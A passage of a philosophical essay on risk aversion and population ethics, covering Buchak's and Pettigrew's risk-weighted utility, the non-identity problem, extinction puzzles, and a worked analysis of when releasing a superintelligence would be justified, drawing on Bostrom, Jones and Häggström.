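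Some will take this as a reason to worry less about catastrophes, and others as a reason to doubt how these contractualists handle risk. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, is in the second group. He starts from Partial Aggregation, the view that enough somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious harm, but no number of trivial harms can. It is hard to say whether this view should treat a small chance of death as a trivial harm or as a serious one that probably won't happen. Francis rejects the most popular versions of both the ex ante and the ex post view, and argues that we should sometimes prevent small risks of serious harm to a large number of people.

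He seems right about this, since a principle that lets one death outweigh 80,000 expected deaths is surely mistaken. But adding up small risks doesn't favour keeping the older technology. Eight billion people also face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from that technology, and their complaints add up to the same total.

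## Choosing for future people and for people who may never exist

Every resident of the town is alive when the officials choose, and has a prospect under each option and an attitude to risk that somebody could ask her about. But most of the people whom a very large catastrophe would affect will live later, or would have lived later if it hadn't happened. Perhaps their interests can justify the caution that the residents' interests couldn't.

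### Future people who are certain to exist

Buchak applies her Risk Principle to climate policy. She treats the people of about the next 200 years as a group that will exist whatever we do, and gives their interests as much weight as ours, or almost as much. An industrious policy allows any level of carbon emissions, while a precautionary policy limits them. Both leave some chance of six degrees of warming. That much warming would be ten times as bad for future people as for us, and would cancel out whatever else the policies had achieved. Her numbers are illustrative.

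| | Present people | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Industrious policy | −1,000 with a chance of 5%, otherwise 500 | −10,000 with a chance of 5%, otherwise 500 |
| Precautionary policy | −1,000 with a chance of 1%, otherwise 0 | −10,000 with a chance of 1%, otherwise 0 |

These are the values of the four prospects to someone who maximizes expected utility and to someone with r(x) = x^2.5, which is close to Buchak's limit on reasonable caution.

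| | Present, r(x) = x | Future, r(x) = x | Present, r(x) = x^2.5 | Future, r(x) = x^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious policy | 425 | −25 | 319 | −764 |
| Precautionary policy | −10 | −100 | −25 | −248 |

If everybody were risk-neutral, everybody would prefer the industrious policy, and ex ante Pareto would favour it. But a future person with r(x) = x^2.5 strongly prefers precaution. She would prefer it even if she were much less cautious, with any exponent above about 1.18. Present people prefer the industrious policy either way.

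We don't know how cautious future people will be, so under the Risk Principle we should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Buchak argues against assuming instead that they will be like us. Elected officials can decide for their constituents because they have their authorization, which future people can't give us. A sample of voters can stand for the rest only if it resembles them, and we have no good reason to think that our attitudes to risk resemble those of future people.

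Officials still have to weigh future people's preference against ours. Buchak argues that future people are at least as numerous as we are and have more at stake, so their preference must count for at least as much. From this she derives the Future Risk-Avoidance Principle: if a decision's largest effects fall on a large group of future people, we should make a very risk-avoidant choice, giving worse consequences much more than proportional weight.

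Her argument works in the example, but only narrowly. Suppose the two groups are equally large, present people are risk-neutral, and we add up everyone's valuations. Precaution is worth 516 more to each future person, and the industrious policy is worth 435 more to each present person, so precaution has the higher total. If we attributed r(x) = x² to future people instead, precaution would be worth only 325 more to each of them and would have the lower total unless they outnumbered present people by more than a third, which they very probably will over 200 years.

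Under the principle, it also matters what we give up by taking precautions. The strong Precautionary Principle, which Buchak wants to replace, requires us to prevent a serious environmental harm whenever we can't rule it out. On her view, we should accept the risk if the benefit is large enough. If the industrious policy gave people about 1,090 instead of 500 when the climate stayed stable, even a future person with r(x) = x^2.5 would want it. Maximin doesn't favor either policy, because the worst outcome for future people is −10,000 under both.

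The industrious policy raises each future person's exposure from 1% to 5%, so each of them has a complaint of her own. Their complaints would be exactly as strong if the policy instead ruined the lives of a random 5% of future people through unconnected accidents, and precaution cut this to 1%. So these complaints don't support societal risk aversion, even though the warming would strike future people all at once. The town's residents had no such complaint against the common-fate option, which gave them the same exposure as the lottery or a lower one.

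The wording of the Future Risk-Avoidance Principle obscures this difference because it refers to the consequences of a decision, not to what happens to each person. When Buchak compares the principle with maximin, she assumes that each consequence has a single utility, perhaps found by combining everybody's well-being. If the town's officials applied the principle to these utilities, it would require them to hold the lottery. Her argument supports caution about each future person's prospect, but it doesn't support the officials' use of the principle.

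### When the choice decides who will exist

Buchak's future people exist under both policies. In reality, a major climate policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after a few generations different people would exist under the two policies. Derek Parfit made this point about policies in general, and the puzzles it raises are called the non-identity problem.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use the following case to show what can go wrong if we defer to future people's attitudes to risk. A woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The earlier child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The later child is certain to be moderately satisfied, and would grow up bold. For illustration, suppose that being very happy has a welfare of 10, being very unhappy 0 and being moderately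 satisfied 4, and that the risk function r(x) is x² for the cautious child and √x for the bold one. The cautious child values the gamble at 2.5, which is less than the certain 4, while the bold child values it at 7.1, which is more. So whichever child the woman has, she should have had the other one by that child's standard.

The natural remedy is to judge each option by the attitude to risk of the child who would exist if she took it. Suppose she is choosing where to raise a child who will have the same even chance of a happy or unhappy life anywhere. A quiet suburb would make the child cautious, and the city centre would make the child bold. The suburb is slightly nicer, which adds 1 to the child's welfare however things turn out. The cautious child's prospect is worth 3.5 by that child's standard, and the bold child's is worth 7.1 by the bold child's own. By this rule she should choose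 the city, even though the child's life will be worse there whether it turns out happy or unhappy.

When we know nothing about the children's attitudes to risk, Buchak's default applies the same risk function to every possible child, which avoids both puzzles. A harder problem remains even if we know which risk function to use.

To calculate a person's REU for an option, we need her welfare in each of its possible outcomes. Mogensen points out that someone who doesn't exist in one of those outcomes has no welfare level there, so her REU for the option is undefined. Her expected utility is undefined for the same reason. We therefore can't use ex ante Pareto to say that one option gives her a better prospect than another, or apply the justifiability test on her behalf.

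Suppose that 1,000 children will later be born in the town if anyone survives, each with a welfare of 1, and that they will be the same children whoever survives. They are certain to exist under the lottery, but have only a 91% chance of existing under the common-fate option in the 9% version. We can't say that the lottery gives them a better prospect, because they have no prospect under the common-fate option to compare it with. The residents still have a prospect under each option, and they still prefer the common-fate option.

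An ex post rule can handle this case because each outcome has a definite total. Under the common-fate option, either everyone lives or nobody does, so the total is 2,000 or 0. Under the lottery, it is 1,900. A utilitarian can take the expected value of these totals without considering any individual's prospect, and officials can still apply a risk function to the total. But respecting people's attitudes to risk, as Mogensen understands it, requires us to start from each person's own REU, and that method fails for possible people.

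### Trying to give possible people a prospect

We could count only the people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this perfectly reasonable. Contractualists have to say something similar about the non-identity problem even when no risk is involved. If we create people with good lives when we could have created different people with better lives, we haven't wronged anyone, so whatever is wrong with our choice must be impersonal. But counting only people who are certain to exist makes respect for people's attitudes to risk nearly irrelevant to the long-run future, since hardly anyone who might live in a thousand years is certain to exist. The philosopher Rahul Kumar objects that duties to particular people normally take priority over other reasons, so this approach would always put present people first. Mogensen answers that our usual view of that priority may be wrong.

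Alternatively, we could say that a person who never exists has a welfare of zero. Several philosophers accept this view, and Mogensen admits that it would defeat his argument, but he finds it incredible. Someone who doesn't exist has no height or weight, and he thinks she has no welfare either, not even zero.

Even if the proposal were believable, it would have strange results when combined with caution. Suppose a couple will have one child, who has a 99.9% chance of a life worth 1 and a 0.1% chance of a life worth −1. If we treat the child as one definite person with r(x) = x², the prospect is worth 0.996. But which child they have depends on the moment of conception, so suppose there are a million equally likely candidates. Each candidate has about a one in a million chance of a good life, which gets a weight of about one in a trillion, and a one in a billion chance of a bad life, which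 gets a weight of about two in a billion. The candidates' REUs add up to about −0.002. The couple's choice now counts as slightly bad overall merely because we don't know which child they will have. A planner who applied this reasoning to humanity would oppose almost all future births.

The remaining possibility is to evaluate a person's prospect on the assumption that she exists. Mogensen considers a rule with three steps. We list the possible populations, value each one by adding up its members' REUs on the assumption that it exists, and then take the REU of those values. If the population is fixed, the rule amounts to adding up everyone's REU.

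A counterexample that he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson has three equally likely states and uses r(x) = x² throughout.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble G | Afryea 4, Csaba 0, Beom-seok absent | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10, Csaba absent |
| Gamble H | Afryea 4, Csaba 0, Beom-seok absent | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10, Csaba 1 |

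The gambles differ only in state 3, where Csaba has a life worth living under H and doesn't exist under G. Under G, each state has a different population. These populations are worth 4, 10 and 10, so the REU is 4 + (4/9)(6) = 6.67. Under H, all three people exist in both state 2 and state 3, so the rule treats these states as one population with an uncertain future. If that population exists, Afryea has an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 to her. Beom-seok's prospect is also worth 2.5, and Csaba's is worth 0.25, for a total of 5.25. The REU of H is therefore 4 + (4/9)(1.25) = 4.56, much lower than that of G, even though H only adds a good life and harms nobody.

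The rule fails because it applies a risk function to values that already include one. Expected utility is the same however we group states, but REU can change with the grouping, so we have to calculate it from final outcomes. Mogensen says he knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it isn't, though he doesn't prove that there can't be one. Until someone finds such a principle, a person who wants to be cautious for the sake of people who may never exist can't say which of their prospects she is protecting.

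### From caution to extinction

Someone who cares only about total welfare can ignore this problem, but being cautious about that total leads to a surprising result. Total utilitarians think an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live. Many longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities concern humanity's long-run future, argue on roughly this basis that we should work to prevent extinction. Pettigrew asks what happens if we keep their view of value but replace expected utility with REU. He presents the result as a puzzle about combining two theories, and says he doesn't know what to conclude from it and doesn't want anyone to redirect their donations because of it.

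In his model, a donor compares a fund that makes extinction slightly less likely with one that makes a painless extinction slightly more likely. The unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column, an original calculation, shows the weight each future gets when r(x) = x^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with r(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
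| Middling: long and mediocre, or happy but short | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Either donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and changes the other probabilities in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction therefore makes both the happy future and the miserable one more likely. The happy future starts out a hundred times as probable as the miserable one, so the expected gain is about a billion happy years of life. Saving a hundred young children would add about 7,000 ordinary years of life.

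With r(x) = x^1.5, the ranking reverses. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so making both more likely lowers the REU by about 9 million. The donation that makes extinction more likely raises it by the same amount. This level of caution isn't extreme, since someone with this risk function values an even chance of 100 or nothing at about 35.

Pettigrew concludes that if each of us may use our own risk function in moral decisions, a moderately cautious total utilitarian should favour the fund that hastens extinction. He adds that if we must instead use a group function that gives cautious people extra weight, then probably everybody should favour that fund, because most people are cautious.

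He tests the result by varying his assumptions. It holds if the chance of extinction is 1 in 6, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, and if art and science double the value of the happy future. With r(x) = x^1.6, it holds even if they multiply that value by eight. But if the donations also improve humanity's chances of a better future if it survives, someone with r(x) = x^1.5 soon goes back to preferring the fund that prevents extinction. More cautious people take longer to switch back.

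### How much the result depends on the model

All of these tests use risk functions of the form x^k, which give very improbable good outcomes almost no weight. With r(x) = x^1.5, the miserable future is weighted at only 1.5 times its probability, and the happy future at less than 1/300 of its probability. So the reversal comes mostly from giving so little weight to the best outcome.

Suppose instead that r(x) = 0.1x + 0.9x². This function is more cautious about the worse half of outcomes, giving that half a weight of 72.5% compared with 65% for x^1.5. But it gives the happy future a weight of 1 in a million, and preventing extinction raises the REU by more than 80 million. Pettigrew's own method of averaging produces this group function if risk-neutral people get a tenth of the weight and people with r(x) = x² get the rest. Giving risk-neutral people even about 2% of the weight is enough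 to favour preventing extinction. His conclusion about what everybody should do is therefore much weaker than his conclusion about a single cautious person.

The donor's choice also depends on how much the middling future is worth. That future has a probability of 99%, but in the model it is worth only ten years of happy life for 10 billion people. If it lasts a billion years, an average year of life in it is worth a hundred-millionth of a very happy one, and a year of life during the century before extinction has the same value in the model. Most of us think our lives are better than that. If the middling future were worth 70 happy years for 10 billion people, a donor with r(x) = x^1.5 would favour preventing extinction.

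### Replies in The Monist

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh replied to Pettigrew's paper in the same 2024 issue of *The Monist* that published it. They argue that even if total utilitarians should be very cautious, it doesn't follow that they should hasten extinction.

If the danger is a long and miserable future, we can work on what might make it miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to move a given amount of probability from the miserable future to the middling or happy one than to extinction, because both of those futures are better than extinction. This work would probably also help people alive now.

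Even if only extinction would end these threats for good, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone could bring it about peacefully. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits that his plan would need everybody to comply, with no accidents. Any realistic attempt would involve violence, and if it failed, it could leave the survivors with the miserable future it was meant to prevent. Their argument seems right, and it applies even to people who choose by their own risk functions.

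Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find something odd in the decision theory. In their example, two planets will share the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia (worth 100 for each planet) and a 30% chance of dystopia (worth −100 for each). With r(x) = x², the gamble is worth −2 for one planet, so a cautious planner would prefer an empty planet, worth 0. She could end our civilization now, or first wait to see whether we become able to reach the other planet and prevent a civilization from starting there. There is a 50% chance that we will, and waiting itself loses no value.

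| | Total of −100 | Total of 0 | Total of 100 | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End our civilization now | 30% | 0% | 70% | −2 |
| Wait, then end it | 15% | 50% | 35% | −15.5 |

Waiting halves the chance of dystopia on the other planet and can prevent a gamble that the planner considers unacceptable, yet she prefers not to wait. This is because waiting adds a middle outcome, which lowers the weight of the worst outcome from 0.51 to about 0.28 but lowers the weight of the best outcome from 0.49 to about 0.12. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't say whether this preference is a good enough reason to reject REU. But a planner who aimed to prevent suffering would surely wait, so concern about great risks differs from concern about great suffering.

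Mogensen's narrower objection is that deferring to other people's attitudes to risk is not a consequentialist motive, so it can't be a total utilitarian's reason to hasten extinction. The objection doesn't apply to Pettigrew's conclusion about a person who uses her own risk function, because she isn't deferring to anyone.

### Why extinction would be bad

In the town, the worst outcome was everyone dying, but in Pettigrew's model it is lasting misery, so a risk-averse donor may welcome extinction as a way to avoid that misery. Officials who want to be especially careful about extinction therefore can't justify that care by risk aversion alone. They first need to explain why extinction is so bad.

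Present people's deaths are part of the explanation, but their prospects already include those deaths. The prospects of people who would never exist can't explain the rest, because such people have no prospects. The rest of the explanation is therefore an impersonal reason, such as the value of later lives or of what later generations would achieve.

A reason of this kind can be strong even without a risk function. In the town with 1,000 possible children, the expected total is 0.91 × 2,000 = 1,820 under the common-fate option and 1,900 under the lottery. A risk-neutral total utilitarian therefore chooses the lottery, although every resident prefers the common-fate option. She would still choose it with only 112 possible children, because the impersonal loss would then exceed the threshold of about 111 lives.

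Humanity could have vastly more descendants than that, so a total utilitarian who expects their lives to be good has a very strong reason to prevent extinction, even at some cost to everyone alive. Someone who doesn't think that extra happy lives make the world better can't use this argument. She might appeal instead to the value of humanity's continued existence, but Pettigrew doubts that it is valuable regardless of what people do with it. On his view, we value humanity for its potential to create, understand and love, and a long miserable future would not fulfil that potential. If the town's later generations were likely to have bad lives, the total utilitarian's calculation would favour the common-fate option.

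## A release decision worked through: advanced AI

Developers of advanced AI may one day have to decide whether to release a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, which might cure ageing but might also kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines the decision from the standpoint of people alive now and leaves later generations for future work. He thinks we are like a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and the risks add up. The operation may kill him at once, but if it works he will have many more years in better health. Bostrom objects to writers who compare the decision to Russian roulette, since a person who refuses to play is safe.

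About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly one at a time. Never releasing a superintelligence is therefore close to a spread-out option, though not exactly one, because the old are more likely to die soon than the young and a war or pandemic might still kill very many people together. Releasing it now is close to a common-fate option, though Bostrom notes that some people might survive even if its goals conflicted with ours. The third option is to release it later, when it is safer.

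If there is a 1% chance that advanced AI kills everyone, each person's risk of death is a thousand times as high as it was with the technology that might kill 80 million people. Many estimates for superintelligence are well above 1%. Officials could not tell people that this risk is too small for an individual to worry about.

### A threshold of 97%

Bostrom's simplest model compares releasing a superintelligence now with never releasing it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). If the release succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. A person would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the release fails, everyone dies immediately. Let p be the probability of failure.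 Releasing the system increases a person's life expectancy if

(1 − p)(1,400) > 40,

which is true whenever p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If life after a success were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would be 98.6%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the threshold drops to 33.3% if a success gives people only 20 more years than they would otherwise have had.

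We should not read 97% as the risk we ought to accept. Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls when a superintelligence arrives, and trying to delay it could backfire. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that, all things considered, he would not endorse focusing exclusively on existing people. He regards that focus as one possible component of a more plausible view.

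The model is also neutral about catastrophe. Bostrom mentions that we can read p more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies. A 50% chance that everyone dies is then as bad as a release that is certain to kill a random half of us, provided that survivors live equally long either way. These are the town's original two options on a larger scale, and both give each person the same life expectancy.

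### Adding people's caution

Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He represents this caution by giving each additional year less value the longer a life already is. This is Alice's kind of caution in Buchak's example. We can add Bob's kind by replacing life expectancy with the REU of a person's remaining years.

Suppose she has a years left without the release and G years if it succeeds. The release gives her 0 with probability p and G otherwise, so it is worth r(1 − p)G. With r(x) = x^2.5, which is close to Buchak's limit on reasonable caution, she should accept the release if (1 − p)^2.5 G is at least a, or equivalently if

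p ≤ 1 − (a/G)^0.4.

For lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, the threshold is 1 − (1/35)^0.4, or 75.9%. This treats both lifespans as certain, but the threshold is the same if they vary with a constant yearly risk of death, as the model assumes, because the risk function then divides the value of both by 2.5 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

So even a very cautious person should accept a three-in-four chance of immediate death in return for a one-in-four chance of 1,400 years, if years of life are all that matters to her. If she also values additional years less as her life gets longer, at the rate that Bostrom takes from health economics, the threshold falls to about 65%. (For someone who is cautious only in this second way, it is about 93%.)

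People who are unusually cautious about small exposures can be willing to accept a higher risk of death than others here. The person with the square-root function needed far more compensation for a small exposure than a person with r(x) = x^2.5. But if a success gives her 1,400 years, she would accept a 94% risk of death, much more than the other person would. If a success gives her only 60 years, she would accept 11%, while the other person would accept 15%.

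### When officials are more cautious than everyone else

Many economists discount the future, counting each year as worth slightly less than the one before. Bostrom uses a medium rate of 3%, which greatly reduces the value of living for centuries. The next table, which was calculated for this report, combines this rate with his yearly risks of death. Its last column gives the threshold for officials who apply r(x) = x^2.5 to the average person's remaining years, as the town's cautious officials did to average welfare.

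| If the release succeeds | Each person, r(x) = x | Each person, r(x) = x^2.5 | Cautious officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discount | 97.1% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount | 44.2% | 34.8% | 20.8% |
| 60 years, no discount | 33.3% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 60 years, 3% discount | 15.2% | 9.7% | 6.4% |

The officials agree with the people they choose for when there is no discount, but a discount can lead them to refuse a release that is better in prospect for everyone. Suppose that everyone has the same prospects and the risk function x^2.5, and that the chance of disaster is 30%. In the second row, each person wants the release because 30% is below her threshold of 34.8%, but the officials refuse it because 30% is above their threshold.

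The disagreement arises because each person already risks dying next year without the release, and a cautious person gives that possibility extra weight. To the officials, the number of deaths from age and disease looks certain, since millions of separate risks average out, so only the release seems like a gamble. As in the town's case, people's own caution can't justify a refusal. Officials who want to protect the survival of humanity have a separate reason to refuse that doesn't depend on a risk function.

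### The old and the young

Real people don't all have the same prospects, and the differences matter most when the question is how long to wait. Bostrom's second model gives each person a yearly risk of death of m₀ = 1/40 before the release and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a success. The chance of disaster starts at p₀, and safety research lowers it at a continuous rate k, so it is p₀e^(−kt) after t years. Someone who wants to live as long as possible should wait until it has fallen to

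(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

After that, another year of research would reduce her risk from the release by less than it would cost her in ordinary risk of death. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this level is 18.6%. She should therefore wait eight months if the chance of disaster starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. (The formula reproduces the paper's table of waiting times apart from one entry. If the chance starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

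We can adapt the formula to different ages by changing m₀. When the chance of disaster starts at 50%, a person who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait 12.7 years, while a person who expects to live another 5 years should want the release at once. The following table, also an original calculation, shows what each person gets from an immediate release and from a release in ten years. The last two rows give REU, with the years as utilities.

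| Person | Release now | Release in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Expects 5 more years, r(x) = x | 700 | 161 |
| Expects 60 more years, r(x) = x | 700 | 988 |
| Expects 5 more years, r(x) = x^2.5 | 99 | 4 |
| Expects 60 more years, r(x) = x^2.5 | 99 | 237 |

The old person has a better prospect if the release happens now, and the young person has a better prospect if it happens later, whatever their attitudes to risk. Ex ante Pareto therefore doesn't rank the two dates. Some old people will want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and some young people will want to hurry for their parents' sake, but Bostrom thinks these concerns might roughly cancel.

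Assuming a constant yearly risk of death makes waiting look more harmful than it is. If each of 8 billion people had a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, 200 million would die annually, over three times as many as actually do. Most people's deaths are decades away, so a short delay does them little harm. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the best wait when the chance of disaster starts at 20% increases from eight months to about eleven years. If the death rate rises to 1% by then as the people waiting grow older, the best wait is still nearly nine years. The 97% threshold doesn't change because it depends only on how long people live on average.

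There is more agreement about a very short pause. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In his illustrative scenarios, the chance of disaster falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first three or four months, and then more slowly. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists and being prepared to pause before releasing it widely. If the chance of disaster is 50% when those months begin, anyone who expects to live at least two more years has a better prospect if the developers wait until the months are over. Ex ante Pareto still doesn't strictly favour the pause, because some people will die during it. For the same reason, the principle won't often help with a decision that affects the whole world.

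### Different estimates of the risk

People also disagree about the probabilities. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book calling for a worldwide ban, think disaster is almost certain. By the table's thresholds for cautious individuals, a person who accepts the lower estimate will usually want the release, and a person who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares never will. People disagree, too, about whether success would mean 1,400 years of life or a much smaller benefit.

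The form of ex ante Pareto that requires shared probabilities therefore doesn't apply. Even if everyone did want the release, their agreement could be spurious, with some people expecting one future and the rest expecting another.

An official could add up everyone's valuations, but this needs a separate defence, partly because the result depends on people's attitudes to risk. Suppose there are equally many people of each age in the table. For each pair of one old and one young person, releasing now has the higher total if r(x) = x (1,400 against about 1,150), but waiting does if r(x) = x^2.5 (241 against 198).

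The official also has to decide whose probabilities to use. If she lets people use their own, those who expect success will dominate the total. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% values the release at 1,330 years, a gain of 1,290. Someone who is certain that it will kill her values it at zero, so she loses only 40 years. One optimist therefore outweighs 32 people who are convinced that everyone will die. It is hard to believe that 32 people should have to accept what they regard as certain death because one person is optimistic. The official needs a probability that she can defend on the evidence, and she can't get one by adding up people's valuations.

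She might also want to give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this generally favours an earlier release, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. But an 80-year-old has already had many more years than a 20-year-old, so it is not obvious that she is worse off, even though she has fewer left. To separate these considerations, Bostrom imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, with a condition that will kill both of them at 30. A single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. He thinks their claims are equally strong, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger because she has less time left. On either view, having already lived longer does not weaken a person's claim.

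Bostrom rejects the view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from living longer. Someone who accepts that view will want a much longer wait, because centuries of extra life would be worth less and the young would have the most to lose. Bostrom seems right that people's reluctance to live to 150 mostly reflects how ill they expect to be. His argument is weaker if we think that a person who dies at 20 has missed something that a person who dies at 80 has not.

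### What safety is worth

Jones assumes that advanced AI will be developed and asks how much we should spend to make it safer. This corresponds to the redesign in our earlier example. He values a life at $10 million, roughly what U.S. agencies use. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of U.S. economic output per head (about $85,000). If the disaster might happen in the next twenty years, avoiding it completely would be worth about 5% of GDP a year over that period.

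Spending won't eliminate the risk, so Jones models how effective it might be. In his main case the risk is 1%. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and even unlimited spending could remove only half. He concludes that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

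These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Lowering each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

We can avoid this problem by asking how much a given budget must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. A programme that costs 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. In Jones's main case, it would lower that risk by only about 0.033 points. For the programme to be worthwhile, safety research would have to be about two and a half times as effective as he assumes, or the risk two and a half times as high. Either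 is quite possible, since the researchers' median estimates are five or ten times his 1%. The $100,000 figure shows that reducing the risk is worth a great deal, but we can't tell how much to spend without also knowing what the spending would achieve.

The case for such spending doesn't depend on societal risk aversion, since the $100,000 is the same whether people would die together or separately. It doesn't depend on valuing future generations either, though Jones finds that valuing them even modestly would justify spending much more. Officials shouldn't apply a risk function to the $100,000, because the value of a statistical life already reflects people's caution about small risks. If everyone has the risk function x^2.5, the inferred value is about 2.5 times what it would be if they were risk-neutral.

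If the programme lowers each person's risk by enough to outweigh her share of the cost, releasing the system with the programme is better by ex ante Pareto than releasing it without. Companies may still not pay for the programme, because they bear only a small part of the danger. Jones thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

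### Nobody asked the people at risk

So far we have inferred what people would want from how long they might live and how cautious they are. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks whether anybody has obtained their permission. He imagines a taxi driver who approaches a rising drawbridge and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. Häggström then considers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release the model GPT-5 in August 2025. Unlike the taxi driver, Altman had asked hardly any of the people at risk. There were also far more of them, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, though the possible benefits were far greater than saving five minutes.

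Häggström would not object to a 1 in 10^30 chance of disaster, which is much smaller than the risk of dying when we cross a street. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might protect us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a limit like this to each release separately. If every new model carries a 2% risk, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them.

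Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out both what people actually want and whether they consent. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for a chance to live to 1,000. She may care about future generations, for instance, which a calculation of her own remaining years leaves out. Going ahead on the grounds that she is confused about her real preferences would be paternalistic. He also finds it shockingly elitist to say nothing about consent, and would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

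The first part of this criticism is a good reason to distrust inferred preferences. By our formula, a person with 40 years left and r(x) = x^2.5 should accept a gamble with equal chances of immediate death and 226 more years of life. If most people would refuse, we have described them wrongly. They may be more cautious than Buchak thinks reasonable, care less about very distant years, or care about things other than how long they live. Bostrom notes that what people say they prefer may differ from what is best for them on his measure, and that they may care about possible future generations. Our thresholds therefore depend on certain assumptions about people, and we can't use these thresholds to infer how anyone would vote.

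The second part would still matter if we had described people perfectly. A surgeon may know that an operation would lengthen a patient's life and be able to predict that he will choose it, but she still has to ask him, because predicting his consent doesn't give her permission to operate. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help him make it, whoever ought to decide. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that a developer can't use the calculation as a substitute for asking.

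It is harder to say what would count as asking for consent when the risk falls on everyone. Häggström recognizes that giving each person a right to refuse would in effect ban any project that affects many people, and that a majority vote would expose the losing side to a risk they rejected. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom he cites, thinks we shouldn't call anything informed consent if individuals can't opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical concept doesn't fit, and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which a well-informed public makes the risks of AI a central issue. A vote would at least correct the strangest feature of adding up valuations, which is that one optimist can outweigh 32 people who expect to die.

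People who are close to death could object that nobody has asked them about a delay either. On Bostrom's assumptions, a person who expects to live five more years loses over 500 years of life expectancy if the developers wait ten years. Häggström's demand for consent applies to a release but not to a delay. Most of us would agree with him, because we think it is worse to kill people than to fail to rescue them from old age. This asymmetry is plausible, but voters ought to consider the old person's loss too.

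The demand for consent doesn't support an aversion to deaths that happen together. Developers would need permission just as much if their AI system would kill 1% of people in separate accidents over the following year. And if a well-informed majority voted for a release, officials could not cite lack of consent as a reason to overrule the vote.
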